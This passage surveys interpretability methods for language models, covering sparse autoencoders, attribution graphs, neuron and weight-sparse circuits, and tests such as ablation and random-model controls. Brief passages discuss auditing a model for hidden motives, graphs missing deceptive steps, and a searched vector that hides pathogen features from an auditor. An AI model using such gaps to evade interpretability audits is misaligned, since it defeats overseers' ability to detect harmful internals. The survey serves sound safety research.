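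The theoretical argument uses a vector with two parts. The first is a fixed cue of strength 1, such as the direction for "wait". The second also has an average squared length of 1, but it is spread randomly over many directions because people can express the same reasoning in many ways. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$, the best sparse description shrinks every value by 0.25 and sets values smaller than that to zero. The cue keeps a strength of 0.75. If the second part covers 100 directions, its typical value is only about 0.1, and on average 0.24% of its squared length survives. With 10 directions, 24% would survive. This idealized model assumes the dictionary already contains the right directions, so it gives a reason to expect the problem in real SAEs but doesn't show that it occurs there.

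The researchers compared two collections of reasoning texts, one of them on difficult mathematics, with ordinary web text. They ranked features by the difference in average activation between the reasoning texts and the ordinary text, divided by the standard deviation (Cohen's $d$), and kept the top 100 in each setup. They then inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into 64-token passages of ordinary text.

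| Property of the top 100 features | Share across the 14 main setups |
| --- | --- |
| More than half of the activation falls on 30 tokens | 30–78% |
| Inserted tokens raise activation at least slightly ($d \ge 0.2$) | 45–90% |
| Inserted tokens raise activation strongly ($d \ge 0.8$) | 23–66% |

In further tests on two Gemma 2 models, the share of features with at least a slight rise in activation was as low as 43%. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried several ways of inserting tokens and counted the strongest effect for each feature. Even so, the strong effects alone show that a large difference in a feature's activation between reasoning and ordinary text is weak evidence that it is a reasoning feature.

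Ma and colleagues next examined 248 features that had not responded to inserted tokens. Gemini 3 Pro wrote texts that contained no reasoning but might activate a feature, and reworded solutions so that they might not activate it. It classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

They also strengthened three of the top features in Gemma-3-12B and tested the model on two sets of hard questions. They report minimal changes or a loss of accuracy, but the loss was large for one feature, which lowered accuracy on science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing on these four-option questions would give 25%, so the steered model probably often failed to give a usable answer. The drop suggests that strengthening the feature damaged the model, so it doesn't show what the feature represents.

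Ma and colleagues point out that their results concern single features. A model may represent reasoning through many features together, or one feature may respond to both a phrase and some aspect of the reasoning. Their definition is also strict, because it requires a feature to keep responding when the text is reworded. A feature that responds to "wait" can still help change how a model writes, though "reflection" would be the wrong label for it.

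### Are the features useful?

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training examples. Linear probes on the model's own vectors did better than classifiers built on SAE features and needed much less compute. Partly because of this result, the team made basic SAE research a lower priority.

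Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAE features help a classifier when data is scarce, categories are rare, labels are wrong or test texts differ from the training texts. The features did not consistently beat simple methods in any of these conditions. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that promising early results misled them and disappeared once they found a strong method for comparison. They also doubt that a lower rebuilding error makes an SAE more useful, although researchers often judge new designs by it. The two studies are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

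The main reply is that these tests use SAEs for a job that other tools do better. Barez and colleagues recommend probes and similar methods for known concepts, and regard SAEs as a tool for discovering which features exist. An SAE can find a property that nobody thought to label, and a comparison on labelled data doesn't measure this.

The reply is reasonable but so far has little evidence behind it. Two of the tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues tried, finding misleading correlations in data and spotting poor-quality datasets, do resemble discovery. SAEs looked promising on both until simpler methods achieved similar results. Independent component analysis, a much older statistical technique, also works without labels, and Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which it performed about as well as SAEs.

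A fair test would give two groups of investigators the same model and the same amount of time, give only one group an SAE, and count how many of each group's findings independent evidence later confirms. The group without the SAE should have strong alternatives, including a search of the training data where possible. In the hidden-motive audit of Claude Haiku 3.5, such a search usually revealed the answer almost immediately.

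When a researcher has no particular hypothesis about a model, an SAE can supply candidates, but each still needs testing. For a feed-forward layer, a transcoder is usually a better choice than an SAE trained on the layer's output. But Arora and colleagues found that neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features. Neurons also need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error, so they may be worth trying first.

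### What is available for open models

Several teams have published trained dictionaries, so it isn't always necessary to train a new one. The table gives the sizes of the versions that Ma and colleagues or Paulo and colleagues tested.

| Model | Release | Type | Features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 | Gemma Scope | JumpReLU SAE | 16,384 |
| Gemma 3 | Gemma Scope 2 | JumpReLU SAE | 16,384 |
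| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope | Top-k SAE | 32,768 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Galichin and colleagues | SAE | 65,536 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Paulo and colleagues | Skip transcoder | 131,072 |

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 later in 2025, even though its researchers had made SAEs a lower priority in March. Neuronpedia, a public website, lets people browse features from several of these releases without running a model. Barez and colleagues name the two Gemma Scope releases as the main open resources for models above 10 billion parameters.

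All the models in the table date from 2024 or 2025. A dictionary works only for the model and layer it was trained on, so anyone explaining a newer model that has no dictionary has to train one. Paulo and colleagues trained each of theirs on 8 billion tokens of text, for models with at most about 2 billion parameters.

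## Connecting parts across blocks into circuits

Explaining how active features or neurons produce an answer together requires tracing which parts of the early blocks affect which parts of the later ones, not just listing what is active. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic do this with attribution graphs. Each graph covers one prompt and usually one output token. Most of its nodes are transcoder features, and each edge measures how much one node adds to another.

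### Building an attribution graph

The first step is to replace the feed-forward layers. An ordinary transcoder imitates a single layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that feed-forward layer and all later ones. If $r^l$ is the vector that enters the feed-forward layer of block $l$, the feature activations $a^l$ and the imitated output $\hat{y}^l$ are

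$$a^{l} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{l}\, r^{l}), \qquad \hat{y}^{l} = \sum_{k \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to l}\, a^{k}$$

This design shortens the graphs because several layers often repeat the same work. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version needed only features in the first layer. But the repetition may matter, because in the longer graph Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other from layer to layer, which the shorter graph doesn't show.

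The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, had 30 million features. In an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the feed-forward layers with 10 million features. The altered model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of prompts, excluding those where the original was wrong or at least 80% confident. They excluded the high-confidence prompts so that very easy predictions wouldn't inflate the figure.

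The second step corrects the altered model for one prompt. Researchers run the original model on that prompt and add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original. They also fix the attention weights and the divisors used in normalization at their values from that run. The corrected model then produces exactly the same output as the original. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

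With these values fixed, the effect of one feature on the input of another is linear. The edge from source $s$ to target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes between the two features, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its value before the activation threshold. Here is an invented example for a "Texas" feature:

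| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Dallas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "State" feature | 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| "Canada" feature | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Error node | | | 0.6 |
| Total | | | 3.0 |

If the threshold is 1.5, the "Texas" feature is active. Without the "Dallas" edge, the total would be 1.0 and the feature would be inactive.

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the last step is pruning. Researchers take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into each node to add up to 1. If $N$ is the matrix of these scaled edges, the influence of every node on every other through paths of any length is

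$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

The researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then remove weak edges between them. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. They then label the remaining features and combine similar ones into groups by hand.

### From "Dallas" to "Austin"

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model completes one of their prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It might have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or memorized a link between the two cities.

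In the graph, features for the word "Dallas" activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that Lindsey and colleagues call "say a capital", because it promotes the names of capitals. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both activate a "say Austin" group, which raises the score of the token "Austin". Besides this two-step route, the graph has direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypass Texas.

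To test the two-step route, the researchers changed these features in the original model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model give answers that weren't capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". These changes in the output are good evidence that the model uses a representation of the state. The effects on other features are weaker evidence, because the intervention method fixes some of them in advance.

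The addition problem 36 + 59 allowed a more precise prediction. Its graph had separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. But when they suppressed the features for a final 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 and 6 in the last place would have given 92. The graph correctly showed the separate paths but did not predict the exact effect of changing them.

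The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of deleting the first feature. The researchers also made the same changes to the corrected copy and the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Long chains in a graph therefore need more testing than single edges.

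### What the simplifications leave out

The most serious omission comes from holding the attention weights fixed. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show why attention selected that word, presumably because it followed an earlier "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question but didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. Ameisen and colleagues say that many graphs are "essentially useless" for this reason.

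Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add attention to the graphs. If the vectors at the query position $i$ and the key position $j$ are sums of feature directions $d_s$ and $d_t$ with activations $a_s$ and $a_t$, a head's attention score (ignoring normalization and a constant scaling factor) is

$$\sum_{s}\sum_{t} a_s\, a_t\; d_s\, W_Q W_K^{\top}\, d_t^{\top}$$

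An explainer could then find, for example, that a pair of "Aunt" features raises the score. But with 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for every head. Several heads may also perform a task together, so even a complete list of pairs for one head could be misleading.

Error nodes have no inputs, so a trace that reaches one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues tried to find out why Haiku refused a malware request with garbled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to its source.

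They use two scores to measure this problem. The completeness score is the share of input to the influential nodes that doesn't come from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens. Suppose error nodes supply 20% of the input to every node. Completeness is then 0.80 regardless of path length, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if every path has two steps, and 0.41 if every path has four. This helps explain the advantage of cross-layer transcoders. On one example prompt, they had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 for ordinary transcoders. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports completeness of about 0.95 and replacement of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Those scores come from other models and prompts,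 so they don't show that its transcoders are better.

The graphs also omit inactive features, which can be part of an explanation. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan doesn't show the suppressed features, so the researchers had to find them by comparing it with a graph for an invented person, Michael Batkin.

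Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. This is an informal judgement by the method's developers, who also chose the prompts, so it isn't a success rate for arbitrary prompts. When a graph was useful, they usually understood the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting follow-up tests.

Training the transcoder takes longer. Ameisen and colleagues estimate 210 hours on one H100 processor for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion version with a larger transcoder. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library that builds graphs for popular open models. The Neuronpedia website displays these graphs.

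### Tracing circuits through neurons

Arora and colleagues instead use the model's own neurons as nodes. They measure sparsity by how few nodes a circuit needs to reproduce a behaviour. Let $m$ be the score of the correct answer minus the score of a wrong one. They calculate $m$ for the full model ($M$), with only the circuit intact ($C$), with only the circuit removed ($\bar{C}$), and with all nodes removed ($\varnothing$). "Removing" a node here means fixing it at its average activation. Then

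$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. This completeness score is unrelated to the one for attribution graphs. Suppose $m$ is 4 for the full model, 3.6 for the circuit alone, 0.4 for the model without the circuit and 0 with everything removed. Faithfulness is then 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

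The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on four kinds of subject-verb agreement. In "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each kind and tested the circuits on 40 others. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures, although the model has about 459,000 neurons at every token position. Circuits built from SAE features of the feed-forward output needed a similar number of nodes.

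Two choices made the neurons competitive. The first was to use the neurons' activations. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of a feed-forward layer's output, which mix many neurons, and switching to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The second was to use a better estimate of each neuron's effect on the answer, calculating gradients in a copy of the model with attention weights and other nonlinear parts held fixed. Because the attention weights are fixed, this method doesn't explain how the model computes its attention pattern either, although the researchers tested the final circuits in the unmodified model.

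They also traced the Dallas question in the chat version of the model and found 257 important neurons. From these, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups matching those in Haiku. Strengthening or suppressing any of the groups except the "state" group changed the model's top answer. Across 50 questions about state capitals, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most cases. The agreement between two models and two kinds of nodes is encouraging, but the researchers knew which groups to look for when they chose the 23 neurons.

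Ameisen and colleagues found neurons clearly worse than transcoder features, but they selected neurons by how active they were. Arora and colleagues object that they should have selected them by their effect on the output. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features, not with cross-layer transcoders for the same model, so their result doesn't settle which units give the more readable graph. Even the circuit for subject-verb agreement was hard to read, because it needed about 100,000 edges to reach over 80% faithfulness. How far anyone can trust the labels also depends on whether single neurons have simple meanings, which is disputed.

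### Training a model to have readable circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the model instead of the method of analysis. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

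They then chose 20 simple tasks with two possible answers and removed as many nodes as possible while keeping the error on each task low. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on its task.

One of these circuits decides whether to close a piece of text in Python with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps:

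1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron responds to both kinds of opening mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the current position. A positive value leads to a double mark and a negative value to a single one.

Unlike the "Aunt Sally" graph, this circuit includes the reason that attention selects the earlier token.

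The researchers used a second circuit to predict a mistake. The model determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all earlier tokens. Suppose it outputs two when the average is above 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets among ten tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model closes only one. The researchers found that long lists did cause this error, even in ordinary models of similar ability.

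*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) took this further by looking for explanations of single weights. It reports success for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, but not for ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. Circuits for more complex tasks were already less readable, with single concepts spread over several nodes. They think the method is unlikely ever to produce models as capable as the best current ones.

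To explain an existing model, they trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal vectors. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into an ordinary four-layer model. This made the ordinary model much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These preliminary results from two tasks don't show that the two models have the same circuits.

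### Decomposing the weights

Weight decomposition looks for simple parts in an ordinary model's existing weights. It writes each matrix as a sum of parts that read one direction and write another:

$$W = \sum_c u_c\, v_c^{\top}, \qquad xW = \sum_c (x \cdot u_c)\, v_c^{\top}$$

Each part $c$ measures how much of $u_c$ the input contains and adds that amount of $v_c$ to the output. Since a model's query and key matrices can be split in the same way, this approach could also help explain attention patterns.

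A matrix has many such decompositions. For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix is the sum of a part that copies the direction (1, 0) and one that copies (0, 1), but it is also the sum of parts that copy (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The matrix alone doesn't determine which decomposition to use, so researchers need a further criterion.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) split the 24 weight matrices of a four-layer model into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 were still in use at the end. On average, 205 of these mattered at any one token position. That is about 2%, but still a lot to read for a model with about half as many parameters as GPT-2 small.

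In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) require each part to read or write features found in the model's internal vectors. They applied this method to Qwen-3-8B, a much larger model, and recovered mechanisms from a well-known circuit that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This is a useful check, but it doesn't show how well the method would work on a behaviour nobody had already explained. The parts may also inherit faults from the features, such as splitting and absorption.

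The papers behind these methods present no circuits for mixture-of-experts models, only expectations about them. Arora and colleagues think that neurons may be a good basis for circuits in these models because each token uses only a few of the feed-forward networks. Gao and colleagues suggest that this kind of sparsity might reduce superposition. A graph for such a model would also have to explain why the router selected particular networks. If researchers held that selection fixed, as they do with attention weights, the graph would leave it unexplained.

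### How far a single circuit generalizes

Testing a circuit can show that a mechanism operates on certain prompts, but other mechanisms may produce the same answer too. On almost every prompt they studied, Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel paths, including the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". Graphs can also make one mechanism look like several, because two graphs with different features may describe the same process. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", but found no feature that was active in all of them. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew.

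An explainer can build graphs for several similar prompts and compare them to find out what carries over from one prompt to another. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) looks for features that play the same role in graphs about two different entities. As a control, it changes the same number of unrelated features in the same layers.

Researchers can also calculate connections between features from the weights alone, without choosing a prompt. But many of the strongest connections join features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. Ameisen and colleagues got clearer results by including only features that were active on two-digit addition problems. For most behaviours, listing all the relevant inputs is harder.

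The parts of a circuit usually do other things too. Even in the sparse model, the quotation-mark circuit uses only nine of the 41 connections that its four main components have to the rest of the network. Some of its nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code. The circuit explains how the model closes quotation marks on the tested examples, but not everything its parts do.

This matters most when an auditor is looking for something dangerous. If a graph shows a deceptive step and an intervention confirms it, the auditor has good evidence of a problem. But Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding no such step would be only modest evidence of safety, because their method could easily miss one.

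## Testing whether an explanation holds

Suppose a circuit trace suggests that one attention head supplies the answer to a question. Five tests can support or undermine this claim. The table lists them in a sensible order, with what an explainer can conclude from each outcome about the texts tested.

| Test | Outcome in favour | Outcome against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the part | The output changes, so it depends on the part | The output stays the same, so the part is unused or other parts replace it |
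| Swap in its value from another input | The output shifts towards the other input's answer, so the part carries information that separates the two inputs | The output doesn't shift, so the information may take another route |
| Do the same to random parts | The effect is much smaller, so it is specific to the chosen part | The effect is similar, so the first two tests may show only general damage |
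| Repeat the analysis on a model with random weights | The score is much lower, so it reflects something learned in training | The score is similar, so it isn't evidence of a learned mechanism |
| Repeat it on reworded text | The explanation stays the same, so it isn't tied to one wording | The explanation changes, so it is too narrow or the model itself works differently on the new text |

### Removing a part

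Researchers remove a part by replacing its output with zero, with its average over many texts, or with its output on an unrelated text. Suppose a value normally lies between 8 and 12 and averages 10. Replacing it with 10 keeps it within the normal range, but replacing it with zero may give the later layers a vector unlike any they received in training. Any damage to the model's output could then come from the unfamiliar vector rather than the missing information. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites evidence that the choice of replacement changes which parts seem important.

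Removal can also have too small an effect, because the rest of the model partly makes up for the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this "self-repair" for single attention heads in several families of models. They first calculated a head's direct effect (DE), which is the amount that its output adds to the score of the correct next token without passing through any later layer. They then replaced the head's output and compared two changes:

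$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and its replacement adds nothing, the direct effect changes by −0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes replacing a head even raised the score.

Part of this comes from normalization. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. If the divisor changes from $S$ to $S'$ and no later layer reacts, the score changes by

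$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

With a score of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02, the first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51. The score falls by only 0.21, although no other part has replaced the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, but they treat this as a rough indication.

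Some neurons also partly cancel what earlier heads add. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by 0.3. This is the head's total effect, and measuring only its direct effect of 1 would overestimate it.

In other cases, the model has real backups. In GPT-2's circuit for completing the sentence about Mary and John, some heads copy "Mary" to the output. If researchers remove them, other heads start to copy the name, so the first heads seem less important than they are. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds such backups by measuring each candidate's effect twice, first with the main heads in place and then with them removed. A candidate is probably a backup if removing it lowers the score by 0.05 the first time and by 0.60 the second. Removing an unrelated part has little effect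 either time.

Compensation makes it hard to measure a part's exact effect, but it interferes less with finding circuits. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even when their measured effects shrink. Mistakes are most likely for parts near the cutoff for inclusion in the circuit. Rushing and Nanda suggest either not replacing a part's output with zero or holding normalization fixed during the test.

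### Swapping in a value, and what it says about editing

Causal tracing is a swapping test for facts. In one example, researchers gave a model a sentence about the city where the Space Needle stands, and it predicted "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" reduced this to 0.001. The researchers then copied vectors from the normal run into the noisy run, a few layers at a time, and measured how far the probability recovered:

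$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{normal}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If copying some vectors raised the probability to 0.40, the effect would be 0.43. Those vectors would then carry information that helps the model recall the city.

The idea that a fact is best changed by editing the layers with the largest tracing effect helped motivate ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing one matrix in one feed-forward layer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, had completed correctly. For each fact, they used ROME at several layers to insert a false answer and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect at the same layer.

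The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to change.

ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But this can't be the only reason tracing explained so little. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in editing success on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

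They suggest this is because many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so. Each block adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer may override what other layers contribute. A successful edit therefore doesn't confirm where the model originally stored the fact. It also doesn't refute causal tracing, which measures where information is carried, not where it is easiest to change. The experiments used short English prompts and two models that are small by current standards.

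Later results are more favourable to locating before editing. According to *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), studies of knowledge editing and unlearning (making a model lose certain knowledge) report that edits at located parts work far better than edits at random ones. To explain why this contradicts its own earlier result, the paper proposes that such knowledge sits mainly in feed-forward layers, whose circuits move little during further training, while attention-based circuits move more. A comparison between unlearning biology facts and unlearning the skill of continuing repeated patterns was consistent with this explanation. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless reports that removing located attention heads can remove particular capabilities.

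These findings are compatible with those from GPT-J. Early and middle feed-forward layers may be much better places to edit than random ones, even if tracing a particular fact doesn't help choose among them.

### Comparing with random parts

A large effect from changing part of a model means little if changing any similar part would have done the same. In the experiments on BERT's grammatical information, for example, deleting random directions did even more damage than deleting the supposedly grammatical ones. The random comparison should change the same number of parts and cause a disturbance of the same size.

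*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) shows how to separate the effect of losing what a block computed from the effect of disturbing the stream, using an image model. Suppose a block adds (3, −1, 2) to the stream, so removing it changes the stream by (−3, 1, −2). One control keeps the sizes of these three changes but picks their signs at random, which might give (3, 1, −2). This disturbs every coordinate just as strongly but is unrelated to what the block computed. The study found that how much other blocks compensated depended on what the removed block computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

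An explainer should repeat the control with many randomly chosen parts, because a single one may have an unusually small or large effect. If the part being tested has a larger effect than 99 of 100 matched controls, the effect is unlikely to be general damage.

### Repeating the analysis on a random model

A model with random weights has learned nothing, so it is a useful control for methods meant to find learned features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several random versions of them. One was the model before training. In others, they replaced each weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They also gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred, so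 that no token had a consistent embedding.

For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote descriptions and then used them to judge whether marked tokens in new passages activated the feature. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random versions were similar. Only the version with inconsistent embeddings scored near chance. The autoencoders also often rebuilt the vectors of trained and random versions about equally well. In the smallest models, random versions had clearly lower description scores, and an earlier study of one-layer models also found a clear difference.

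These results are understandable, because even a random network can give each token a distinct vector and pass most of the differences between tokens from layer to layer. An autoencoder can then find a feature for "Monday", and the feature's description will be accurate even though the network has learned nothing about Mondays. Heap and colleagues offer a similar explanation, but leave open whether random layers only preserve this structure or also add to it.

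One further measure did separate the models. It shows whether a feature's activation falls on one token or on many:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the feature's total activation in the passages that activate it most. The entropy $H$ is 0 for a feature that responds only to "Monday" and 3 for one that responds equally to eight different tokens. In trained models, the average entropy rose in later layers, which fits the idea that those layers contain more abstract features. In random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way.

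High entropy alone isn't enough, though, because entropy was also high when every token had an inconsistent embedding, and descriptions of those features were almost useless. A feature is a better candidate for something learned if it responds to many different tokens and a description still predicts its activations.

A high average description score doesn't show that a trained model's features are real, though many may well be, unless the same method scores much lower on a random model. Random labels for probes and shuffled word properties for BERT's embeddings provide the same kind of comparison.

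### Repeating the analysis on reworded text

If a feature list describes how a model understands a sentence, it shouldn't change much when someone rephrases the sentence without changing its meaning. Ladner and Althoff examined this for nine sets of sparse autoencoders and transcoders from five small open models. At the mildest level, they replaced one word with a synonym. At the strongest, a language model rephrased the sentence. They then compared the top 20 features at a chosen word, using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number of different features in both lists together:

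$$J = \frac{n}{40 - n}, \qquad n = \frac{40J}{1 + J}$$

Here $n$ is the number of shared features. The table gives the index for the worst layer, with the approximate value of $n$ in brackets.

| Model | Type | One synonym | Full rephrasing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | Sparse autoencoder | 0.27 (8 or 9) | 0.05 (2) |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.70 (16 or 17) | 0.38 (11) |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.62 (15) | 0.33 (10) |
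| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.46 (12 or 13) | 0.20 (7) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.54 (14) | 0.33 (10) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.56 (14) | 0.21 (7) |

GPT-2's autoencoder had the lowest scores of all nine, so the reductions of 73% and 95% that the paper highlights aren't typical. Averages across layers were higher too, at 0.78 and 0.54 for Gemma 2 2B's autoencoder.

More importantly, these numbers compare a sentence with a vector that an optimizer chose, not with an actual paraphrase. Ladner and Althoff ran the paraphrases through the model and recorded the range of each coordinate at the chosen word. The optimizer then searched all combinations within those ranges for the vector that changed the top features most. If two paraphrases give the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the search also covers (1, 1), which neither sentence produces. Ordinary rewording probably changes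 fewer features.

The same applies to the auditor who stops seeing features about a pathogen. The optimizer searched for a vector that would suppress four biological features. This shows a weakness that an attacker might exploit, but it doesn't show that the reworded request itself would have fooled the auditor.

### A guaranteed limit on the error

A stable feature list isn't necessarily accurate. An autoencoder that always activated the same 20 features would have a perfect overlap score and say nothing about the text. Ladner and Althoff therefore also calculated a limit on how far a replacement can differ from the model. For a transcoder (TC), they looked for the smallest $\delta$ that they could prove for every vector $x$ within the ranges:

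$$\max_j \left|\mathrm{FFN}(x)_j - \mathrm{TC}(x)_j\right| \le \delta$$

The left side is the largest error in any coordinate. For an autoencoder, $x$ itself takes the place of $\mathrm{FFN}(x)$.

Suppose a layer outputs $x$, its imitation outputs $0.9x$, and $x$ can be anything from 1 to 2. The largest error is 0.2, at $x = 2$. An attack that tries $x = 1.8$ finds an error of 0.18, which proves that the largest error is at least 0.18. A verifier passes the whole range through both calculations and rounds outward wherever the exact result is hard to compute. It might prove that the error never exceeds 0.25. Together, the two results would show that the largest error is between 0.18 and 0.25.

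In the real models, the proven limit grew in later layers. In GPT-2, the errors that attacks found also grew, so the verifier's rounding doesn't explain the growth.

The researchers then retrained GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 6 with a penalty on the whole range of possible errors. This lowered the proven limit by about 90% and the average number of active features from 74 to 14. But the median limit was still about 50, even though the ranges for a typical sentence extended only about 0.7 in either direction. For a quarter of the sentences, the limit was above 870. This is a weak guarantee, although the actual errors may be much smaller.

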